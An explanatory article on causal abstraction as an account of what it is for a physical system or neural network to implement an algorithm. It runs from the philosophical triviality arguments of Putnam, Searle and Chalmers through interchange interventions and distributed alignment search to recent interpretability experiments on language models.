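# Causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a system to run an algorithm

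## The problem of implementation and the triviality arguments, 1967 to 2018

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a physical system runs an algorithm when the algorithm is a causally faithful simplification of the system, possibly after redefining the system's variables. They add that such a claim can be true and still explain little, because a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in circumstances not yet observed.

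The question of what it is for a system to run an algorithm is much older than causal abstraction research on neural networks. Cognitive scientists routinely give computational explanations, which account for a capacity by describing an algorithm behind it. As Richmond notes in *How Computation Explains*, neuroscientists hold that the brain sees depth by computing the disparity between the two retinal images, and that it locates sounds by computing the difference between their arrival times at the two ears. The steps in these models are meant to correspond to steps that the brain really takes, whereas a meteorologist who predicts a storm with a computer model does not suppose that the clouds compute anything. Philosophers call the relation between a system and the algorithm it runs *implementation*. The mathematical theory of computation does not specify when a physical system, such as a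 cash register, implements an algorithm, because it deals with algorithms as abstract objects.

### The mapping view

An early answer, which Geiger and colleagues trace to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1967, appeals to a mapping between states. *Computation in Context* (2024) gives a modern statement of it, the "simple mapping account". A physical system P implements a computation M if there is a function f from the states of P to the states of M such that whenever P is in state p1 with f(p1) = m1, and M's rules lead from m1 to m2, P goes into a state p2 with f(p2) = m2. On this view, a calculator adds because pressing 5 and then 7 takes it through states that map to those numbers and into a state that maps to 12.

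The view leaves open what the system is made of, so neurons and silicon can run the same algorithm. That suited functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its role in a system's organization, not its material. But mappings are very easy to find. A *triviality argument* is an argument that a given definition of implementation lets nearly every system implement nearly every computation. Richmond explains how such an argument, if it succeeded, would undermine computational explanation. Vision scientists could no longer dispute which of two algorithms underlies color vision, because the brain would trivially run both. An addition algorithm in the brain also could not explain why people can do arithmetic and rocks cannot, because rocks would run it too.

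### Pails, rocks and walls

The earliest version of the triviality argument comes from the Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss, and William Lycan published it in 1981. In it, a pail of water stands in the sun while currents move through it, microbes breed in it, and enormous numbers of molecules collide. With so much going on, some of the changes might by chance briefly match the transitions of whatever program the functionalist attributes to a human mind. The functionalist would then have to grant that the pail has a mind during that time.

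In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, offered a proof that did not depend on luck. It concludes that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs the proof, starting with an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B, so that over seven minutes it runs through ABABABA. The physical premise is that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks around it keep leaving traces on it. A rock's total states in one minute therefore never recur in another, so the sets of states it passes through in each of the seven minutes can be labelled s1 to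 s7 without overlap. If we define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock has gone through abababa. Every transition then matches when we map a to A and b to B. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, any object that never repeats a state, and any stretch of time.

John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail, first in a 1990 lecture and then in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall behind his desk has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so the wall is running WordStar under a suitable interpretation. He concluded that an observer assigns computation to a physical system, and that computation is not intrinsic to physics.

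A smaller example shows the weakness of these pairings more clearly. Suppose a rock warms in the sun for four seconds, passing through states r1, r2, r3 and r4. Afterwards someone makes a table pairing these with the states of a blinking light: r1 with LIT, r2 with DARK, r3 with LIT and r4 with DARK. The pairing fits every transition that occurred. But if a cloud had passed over at the third second, the rock would have cooled into a state that is not in the table, and so is paired with neither LIT nor DARK. A blinker that starts DARK goes LIT next, but a rock that started in r2 in the shade might also have cooled into a state the table doesn't include. Suppose the blinker also has a button that freezes it, which nobody pressed during the four seconds. The blinker's wiring determines what would have happened if someone had pressed it, but nothing in the rock does. Whoever made the table had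 already worked out the blinker's sequence by other means and copied it in.

### Chalmers's reply and its limits

David Chalmers based his reply on this weakness. He argued that the transition rules in a definition of implementation must hold counterfactually. That is, if the system *were* in the state paired with A, however it got there, it *would* move to the state paired with B. The same must be true of every transition in the automaton's table, including those that never occur on a given run. Putnam's rock reproduces only one trace of the automaton. Other critics had objected that states such as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" are unnatural, but Chalmers declined to rely on this objection because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

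Chalmers's paper then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. Let [i, j] stand for clock state i and dial position j. We can pair [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on with the automaton's run from some starting state. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, we pair [1,2], [2,2] and so on with a run that starts from one of those, and continue until every state is covered. The mapping now satisfies the counterfactual requirement, because if the rock were in any of these states, it would go on to a state paired with the automaton's correct next state. Most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and something that can serve as a dial (marks on a rock will do), so the counterfactual requirement alone does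 not save the mapping view from triviality for automata without inputs. Chalmers attributes this to how little structure such automata have for an object to mirror, since they consist of only a few unbranching sequences of states.

An automaton that takes inputs can branch, moving to different states depending on the input. Putnam had conceded that a rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs. He made a weaker claim about these automata, that any system with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviorism. Chalmers found that this claim also holds after a modest repair, which is to give the system a dial and a memory that records every input. For example, suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case.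 With a dial and an input memory added, the first device implements the prime tester under the definition.

Chalmers concluded that the states themselves need parts. The state of a *combinatorial state automaton* is a list of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], each with a finite number of possible values. A rule for each component fixes its next value from the current list and the inputs. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and for every possible combination of values the regions must reliably cause one another to change as the rules prescribe. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, estimates how demanding this is. With 1,000 components of ten values each, there are $10^{1000}$ possible states, and each state constrains the system to one successor among $10^{1000}$. The probability that an arbitrary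 assignment of physical states would satisfy all these constraints is below one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$, so Searle's wall has no realistic chance of implementing such an automaton.

Many thought Chalmers's account was enough, for understandable reasons. It makes implementation an objective matter of whether a mechanism has the right causal organization, which is what engineers check when they build a computer. It allows one machine to run several programs at once, such as a text editor and a clock, without implying that it runs every program. It also does not appeal to what the machine's states mean, so a theory of meaning can build on it without circularity.

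Chalmers left two gaps in his account. First, his definition admits systems in which every component stores a copy of the entire previous state, though intuitively it should not. No such system will ever exist, because a version with three components triples in size at each step and is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after a hundred steps. The second gap has turned out to matter more. Requiring a separate region for each component seems too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the value of a variable from place to place. But if an arbitrary global mapping can define the components instead, the many-part automaton becomes as easy to implement as the unstructured one. Chalmers did not settle how far the requirement could be relaxed. Artificial neural networks make this a practical problem, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many units, and those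 units carry other information as well.

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists twelve authors who responded to the triviality arguments between 1981 and 2015, most of them by adding constraints to the mapping. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, extended the arguments instead. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarizes them as a dilemma for the functionalist: a functional description of a mind either applies trivially to any complex system or is no more than a description of behavior. One way out is to allow only natural groupings of physical states, but Chalmers had doubted that anyone could distinguish these from unnatural ones. In a 2018 survey, Mark Sprevak judged that the arguments refute the classical mapping view and that more sophisticated theories escape them only by accepting other drawbacks. *Computational Implementation* (2016) gives up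 the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and takes physical realization as a primitive notion, as other philosophers have done with knowledge. That avoids the counterexamples but offers little help in finding out which of two algorithms a particular network is running. One critic of Chalmers's constraints suggested in 2012 that finite combinatorial state automata without inputs have trivial implementations, and another argued that Chalmers's account does not block the triviality arguments.

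### Explanation as knowledge of what would change

Chalmers's counterfactuals fit well with James Woodward's theory of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this "interventionist" view, explaining an event means identifying the factors that made a difference to it, and so being able to say what would have happened if those factors had been different. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, so the barometer does not explain the storm. Geiger and colleagues adopt this view and treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation.

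They name Gualtiero Piccinini, Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi as dissenters from that classification. In *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, Rusanen and Lappi question whether accounts of parts and their workings can cover all computational explanation. In their view, some computational explanations track formal dependencies. These explanations show what a task requires and why a certain function meets the requirement, and the same one can apply to a human and a robot whose insides differ completely. *Limitative computational explanations* makes a related point about explanations of why a problem cannot be solved by computation at all, since no intervention would make an unsolvable problem solvable. These are fair objections to the claim that *all* computational explanation is causal. They have less force against a causal account of implementation, which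 concerns the algorithm a given system runs, because two systems that compute the same function may run different algorithms.

Piccinini's position is harder to classify. Serban (2015), in *The scope and limits of a mechanistic view of computational explanation*, describes Piccinini and Sonya Bahar's proposal that computational explanations in neuroscience are a kind of mechanistic explanation. *Limitative computational explanations* counts the mechanistic view as causal. Richmond, however, groups Piccinini with those who ground computation in a system's purpose or function. The disagreement may therefore be more about whether causal structure is sufficient for computation than about whether it matters.

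Richmond's own, more basic objection is that computational explanation needs no theory of what it is to compute. It borrows tools from another field, as engineers do when they model traffic jams with the equations of fluid flow without believing that traffic is a fluid. On this view, algorithms and wiring diagrams need no justification beyond helping cognitive scientists describe the brain's causal structure. Richmond's answer to the rock example is that background knowledge rules out silly mappings. Neuroscientists would not take seriously a model of memory defended on the ground that the brain has "just some mapping" to it. This is probably a good description of practice in neuroscience. But background knowledge rules out such mappings by telling researchers which parts of the brain are causally involved in memory, so Richmond's answer still relies on the causal constraint that Chalmers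 wanted. Where such knowledge is thin, as with a newly trained neural network, researchers still need to say which mappings count.

### An algorithm as a causal model

To make the causal constraint exact, Geiger and colleagues write algorithms as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that fixes its value from the values of other variables. Their example is a small circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. It uses the XNOR function, which returns 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 when they differ:

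- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

B1 is 1 if the first two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ, and B2 is the equivalent for the other two inputs. C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 if they differ. On the input (1,1,1,0), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0.

A *hard intervention* holds a variable at a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's function with a constant. Holding B2 at 1 on the same input makes C equal to XNOR(1,1), which is 1. A3 and A4 keep their values but no longer affect B2, or C through it. The function for B1 is unchanged, so changing A1 to 0 would still make B1 equal to 0, which would make C equal to 0.

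Interventions of this kind can distinguish algorithms that have the same input-output behavior. For example, a second circuit could compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compare the two results. It would give the same output as the first on all sixteen inputs, because in both circuits C is 1 exactly when an even number of the four input bits are 1. But the circuits differ when the input is (1,1,0,0) and the second comparison is held at 1. In the original circuit, the first comparison is between A1 and A2, which are equal, so C is 1. In the second circuit, it is between A1 and A3, which differ, so C is 0.

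## Causal abstraction and the search for algorithms inside neural networks, 2017 to 2024

We could tell the two circuits apart because each comparison had its own variable, which an intervention could hold at 1. A trained neural network is made of neurons, each holding a number called its activation, and no part of it is labelled B2. A researcher who suspects that the network runs the XNOR circuit must say which activations correspond to which variables, and what would show that the correspondence is right. The theory that Geiger and colleagues use for this came out of the more general problem, in causal modelling, of determining when a coarse causal description of a system agrees with a detailed one.

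### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) begin *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* with a coarse description that failed. Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and used diets to raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease and others found the opposite, because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can change the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" does not specify an intervention with a definite effect. Temperature is a better summary, because someone who wants to know how heating a gas changes its pressure can reason about temperature and pressure alone and get the same answer as someone who tracks every molecule.

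Rubenstein and colleagues call the relation that holds in the second case an *exact transformation*. Their definition involves probabilities, but Geiger, Harding and Icard use a version without them:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the detailed, "low-level" model and H is the simpler, "high-level" one. L_i is the detailed model after an intervention i, and Run gives the final values of all of a model's variables. The function τ converts low-level values into high-level values, and ω does the same for interventions. On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and convert the resulting values with τ. On the right side, we convert the intervention with ω and then run the simple model under it. The two sides must be equal for every intervention that ω covers. Total cholesterol fails because ω converts the two diets into the same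 high-level intervention, which can have only one result, while the left side gives two.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this condition is too easy to satisfy. In one example, the first model has a variable X2 that copies X1, while in the second model X1 and X2 are causally unrelated. Suppose we may intervene on the first model only by setting X1, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. If ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", both variables equal 1 in both models after the intervention. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link. With no interventions allowed and only one background condition considered, even two unrelated models pass. Similarly, Putnam's rock matched an automaton only because the match did not have to hold in other circumstances.

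Beckers and Halpern respond with stricter definitions in which τ determines which interventions correspond, so ω can no longer be chosen freely. In the strictest of these, every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. Their *constructive abstraction* also requires that the low-level variables divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for variables to ignore, and that τ determine each high-level variable's value from its group alone. In their example of an election, 99 voters fall into three blocs of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each bloc's total and the winner. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc sets its total, but forcing a single voter to vote yes has no high-level counterpart because it does not determine the total.

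Causal abstraction has several related definitions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on when each is appropriate. Geiger, Harding and Icard build on constructive abstraction, which fits the intuition that an algorithm describes a system by leaving out some of its details.

### A network that runs the XNOR circuit

Their example is a small network with weights chosen by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Every neuron after the inputs applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which turns negative numbers into 0. The first hidden layer computes differences:

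- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of H1 and H2 is above 0, so their sum is the distance between the first two inputs, a = |x1 − x2|. Likewise, H3 and H4 add up to b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output neuron adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

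$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b))$$

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Output y | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The minus sign before 0.99 is essential, because a plus sign would give 1.98 in the last case. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) subtract the same terms in a larger version of the network.

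To map the network to the circuit, we match B1 with the pair H1 and H2, and set B1 to 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 if they differ. We match B2 with H3 and H4 in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0 or less, and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* describes this kind of simplification as three operations: dropping the neurons that match no variable, merging each group of neurons into one variable, and merging numerical values into symbolic ones.

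An *interchange intervention* tests the match by setting an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. The base is the input the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. Suppose the base is (1,1,1,0), for which y is 0.01 and C is 0, and the source is (0,1,0,0), for which H1 is 0 and H2 is 1. If we run the network on the base but give H1 and H2 their source values, a and b are both 1, so y is 0 and the network's answer becomes C = 1. In the circuit, B1 takes its source value of 0 and B2 keeps its base value of 0, and XNOR(0,0) is also 1. The network and the circuit will agree on every other interchange intervention of this kind, because a swap can only produce values of a and b that the table already covers.

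They do not agree if we set the neurons to arbitrary values. Suppose we force H1 and H2 both to 1, which no binary input produces, and leave H3 and H4 at 0. Then a is 2 and b is 0, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which stands for C = 0. But H1 equals H2 and H3 equals H4, so B1 and B2 should both be 1, and C should be 1.

For this reason the maps from neurons to variables have to be *partial*, meaning they leave some states without a value. *Causal Abstraction* gives a recipe for constructing them. For each input, the researcher runs both the network and the algorithm, and assigns the algorithm's value to the hidden state that occurred. States that never occur get no value. If two inputs produce the same hidden state but different values of the algorithm's variable, the recipe fails and the proposed match is wrong. The test can therefore still reject a match when the maps are partial, but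 they limit what it establishes. Saying that this network runs the XNOR circuit implies nothing about what the network would do if damage or tampering pushed its neurons into an unfamiliar state.

Most networks match an algorithm imperfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA depends only on final outputs. If a network and an algorithm both gave the same constant answer, IIA would be perfect whatever steps the algorithm contained, so the score is informative only when the interventions should often change the answer.

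### Why neurons rarely match variables

The hand-built network is unusually tidy because its designers gave each comparison its own pair of neurons. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs, but does not reserve particular neurons for particular variables. Neural network researchers in the 1980s already stressed that a single neuron can help represent many things. In a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Paul Smolensky treated concepts as patterns of activity over many neurons, which may become visible only when one describes the activity in different coordinates.

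Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable, which is not always possible. Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics. A falling object's kinetic energy depends on its mass and velocity, and its potential energy depends on its mass and height. Mass, velocity and height cannot be divided into one group for each kind of energy, because both depend on mass.

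In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a network with two hidden neurons to show how matching variables to individual neurons can fail. The network computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer rotates the input point by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two activations add up to more than 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0,1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1,1). Suppose the first hidden neuron stores the first input. Then replacing its activation on (0,1), the base, with its activation on (1,1), the source, should change the output to "true". But the activations become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we first rotate the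 hidden activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and rotating forward again gives the activations for (1,1), and the network outputs "true".

So the hypothesis about the algorithm was correct, but a researcher who used the wrong coordinates, by looking at individual neurons, would have rejected it.

### Distributed alignment search

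In that example we knew the angle in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks. The researcher supplies an algorithm, chooses a layer, and decides how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables may occupy. The search then repeats these steps:

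1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the chosen layer's activations for each.
2. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates.
3. Replace the base's values with the source's values in the coordinates assigned to the variable under test.
4. Rotate back, and let the network finish its computation from the altered activations.
5. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare its output with the network's.
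6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves toward the algorithm's prediction.

Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. Researchers call the function that re-expresses the activations an *alignment map*. DAS uses a rotation, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues note that the method would also make sense for other invertible functions, including non-linear ones.

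For example, two neurons might have activations (3,1) on the base input and (0,2) on the source input. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives coordinates proportional to the sum and the difference of the two activations. The base has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, while the source has a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. If the sum carries the variable we are testing, we take the source's sum and keep the base's difference. The network then continues from (2,0), where each neuron's activation differs from both its base value and its source value.

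In general, if R is the rotation and P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activations are

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where I leaves every coordinate as it is. Because h′ still depends on the base input, the swap does not hold the neurons at constants, so it is not a hard intervention on them. *Causal Abstraction* therefore extends the theory to *interventionals*, which are any operations that turn one causal model into another over the same variables.

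### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a task that the psychologist David Premack described in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same internal relation, which can be "same" or "different". The correct answer is yes for AABB and for ABCD, and no for ABCC. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, though chimpanzees and two-year-old children need the help of explicit symbols, and pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that the task requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks could not generalize correctly on it. The obvious algorithm is the XNOR circuit with objects in place of bits.

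The network had three layers of ReLU neurons, with 16 or 32 neurons in each. Every object was a random list of numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for objects it had not met in training. The experimenters then asked whether it had learned the two comparisons as intermediate steps. They compared DAS with two methods that keep to individual neurons. One tried blocks of neighbouring neurons and kept the best, and the other used the neuron-by-neuron match closest to the rotation that DAS had found. The IIA scores were as follows, where guessing would score about 0.50:

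| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, best setting | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best block of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the DAS rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The perfect score came from giving each comparison 8 of the first layer's 16 coordinates, so the two comparisons together used all of them. With 2 coordinates for each comparison, DAS still reached 0.97. Scores in later layers are probably low because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data DAS used to learn the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

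Not every hypothesis succeeded under DAS. The experimenters also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. It solves the task equally well, but its IIA stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in all three layers. They then used a second rotation to search for the first object's identity within the coordinates that carried the first comparison, and IIA was again about 0.50. The network seems to have kept whether two objects were the same and discarded which objects they were. This is strong evidence for a hypothesis about a symbolic algorithm in a trained network, though the network was tiny and the task had an obvious solution to look for.

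The same check had a different outcome in their second experiment, which used the language model BERT. The model took two sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and predicted whether the first implied the second. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS again found a perfect IIA, in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But a second rotation could split the coordinates for the word relation into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The coordinates therefore held a record of the two words, from which later layers could still work out the relation. A perfect IIA shows that a set of coordinates controls the output in the way the algorithm predicts, but it does not show that the network has already computed the algorithm's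 variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it had much more random structure to search. The researchers took the result as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure, but it also shows that a high IIA means less when the search space is very large.

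### From small networks to language models

Later in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* introduced Boundless DAS, which learns both the rotation and how many coordinates each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a large language model. Another variant, HyperDAS, trained a second network to find where to make the swap. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, all of these methods still take their training target from an algorithm that someone has already written down, so DAS can only test a hypothesis about what a network computes, not come up with one.

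*MIB* (2025), a benchmark, compared methods for locating an algorithm's variables inside language models. DAS consistently did best, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that learned from the algorithm's predictions. Its advantage over a method that selects ordinary neurons still suggests that rotated directions are generally better units of analysis, although no method found more than weak evidence for the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

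In 2026 researchers use DAS to choose between rival algorithms. For example, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that when language models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, a rough weighing of numeral against unit fits them better than an exact conversion. Researchers also use DAS to look for a single suspected variable, sometimes without success. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), swapping the supposed carry in four-digit problems gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% of held-out problems for one version of a model and 12.5% for another.

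## When an implementation claim explains: representation, prediction and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation as *abstraction-under-translation*. A *translation* is a one-to-one redescription of a system's states in new variables, such as a rotation of a network's activations, and a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any translation is allowed, almost any network implements almost any algorithm that solves its task. This amounts to a triviality argument about neural networks. Geiger and colleagues keep their definition anyway, so they have to say why some true implementation claims explain more than others. Their answer draws on what a system's internal states represent and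 how well an algorithm predicts behaviour not yet observed.

### How B2 could mean "these two are the same"

Computational explanations usually imply that internal states are about something. Suppose a three-year-old correctly judges that two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If we explain this by saying that she runs the XNOR circuit, we imply that something in her head corresponds to B2 and means roughly "those two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs stand for shapes and faces and the output for yes or no. They ask how the states in between get their content, and use three criteria that Harding summarized in 2023. For a state R to represent a property P in a task, R must carry information about P, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for R to misrepresent P.

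In the circuit itself, B2 meets all three. Let 1 stand for a smile and 0 for a frown. When the circuit runs normally, B2 is 1 exactly when the two expressions match, so it carries information about whether they match. The circuit uses that information, because C comes out wrong if B2 is wrong and B1 is right. If both faces smile while we hold B2 at 0, B2 wrongly represents the expressions as different.

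A network that implements the circuit would have the same contents. In the hand-built network, the neurons H3 and H4 together would represent whether the second pair match. The *vehicle*, the thing in the system that carries the representation, is harder to identify after a translation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested in 2007 that a network's vehicles could be sets of points in the space of possible activations of a group of neurons. This suits the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) finds, where activations in one region mean "same" and activations in another mean "different", though no single neuron means either.

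Geiger and colleagues think some translations need more than regions. One of their examples is a circuit in which an intermediate variable already holds the final answer. There they identify the vehicle with an operation on the circuit that would put it into the state of representing sameness. If the first two inputs match and performing that operation doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, the circuit was in a sense already representing them as the same. This is a thin notion of representation, because it defines content by what an experimenter could do to the system.

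### Errors and approximate algorithms

Misrepresentation is harder to find in a network than in the circuit. Suppose a network compares faces with ten possible expressions, and B2 describes it well except that the network treats a smile followed by a smirk as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair, and that the mistake explains its wrong answer. But we could also write a patched circuit, in which B2 is 1 if the expressions match or if a smile is followed by a smirk. The patched circuit fits the network on all 100 ordered pairs of expressions, and the original fits on 99. Strictly, then, the network implements the patched circuit, where B2 represents "the same, or a smile and then a smirk" and is correct for every pair.

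If we always preferred the most accurate algorithm, we would patch it to reproduce every mistake the network makes. Nothing would then count as misrepresentation, and by Harding's third criterion nothing would count as representation either. To call the smirk case an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well. The theory allows this because it extends to approximate abstraction, but it gives no criterion for when the preference is justified. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible grounds. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, so that the original circuit serves as an ideal the network moves toward. Simpler algorithms may also predict better.

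Simplicity does not always decide the matter. Suppose the only expressions are a smile and a frown, and the network classifies a frown followed by a smile as a match. The patched variable is then 0 only for a smile followed by a frown. This is the logical function "if the first face smiles, so does the second", which is no more complicated than XNOR. The network could be computing sameness with errors or computing this other function correctly, and we cannot determine which by intervening on its present behaviour. Researchers face the same choice whenever interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is below 1.

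### From faces to arrows

Geiger and colleagues think that abstraction-under-translation would be enough if we only wanted to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. We are almost never in that position, because we see only a small sample of what a system does, often want to know how it will behave after further training, and care about loosely defined tasks. A mapping from system to algorithm is therefore most useful when it also holds for inputs other than those used to find it.

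Their example is a child who has passed the test with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she runs the XNOR circuit, she should also pass a version with shapes and arrows. She only has to treat "up" and "down" as values of A3 and A4, and B2 will register whether the directions match, just as it did for expressions. If she fails, we should conclude that the first test did not measure the ability we had in mind, and that her B2 represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

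For this to work, new inputs have to set the right vehicle to the right value. Geiger and colleagues expect them to do so when the vehicle is "native" to the way the system works, and to fail when the mapping is too foreign. They do not define "native", which is a gap in their account. Restricting translations to linear ones may be a rough substitute for a definition, though they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. They also cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalize at about the time algorithmic structure replaces memorized answers in their hidden layers.

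Experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues give the argument some support. They used non-linear alignment maps on a task where a language model must identify which of two named people receives something, and these maps reached an IIA of 100% even in untrained models. The held-out test sentences had the same structure as the training examples, so this result does not show that the maps work on new kinds of input. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, IIA was low.

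### Predicting when a language model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested a practical version of the argument. They asked whether knowing which activations carry an algorithm's variables helps to tell, on unfamiliar inputs, whether a model's answer is correct. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they used five tasks:

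- IOI, the task of naming the person who receives something
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds
- RAVEL, which tests recall of facts
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction

Researchers knew the model's algorithm well for IOI and PriceTag, and only partly for the rest.

The most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, is a new use of interchange interventions. In IOI, the algorithm's internal variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. When the model answers a new sentence with the first name, Huang and colleagues take the activations that DAS assigned to the variable and insert them while the model processes other sentences that it already answers correctly. If the new sentence set the variable in the usual way, the model should give the first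 name in those sentences too. The more often it does, the more likely the original answer is to be correct.

They compared this with two standard methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output. The other trains a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations at the last word or symbol of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

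On familiar inputs the results were mixed. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on IOI, against 0.935 for confidence. But the probe did better on PriceTag, by 0.955 to 0.907, and confidence did better on MMLU, by 0.810 to 0.785. Huang and colleagues then changed the inputs in ten ways that should not matter to someone who understands the task. This table gives one change for each task:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe |
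|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| IOI, different language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
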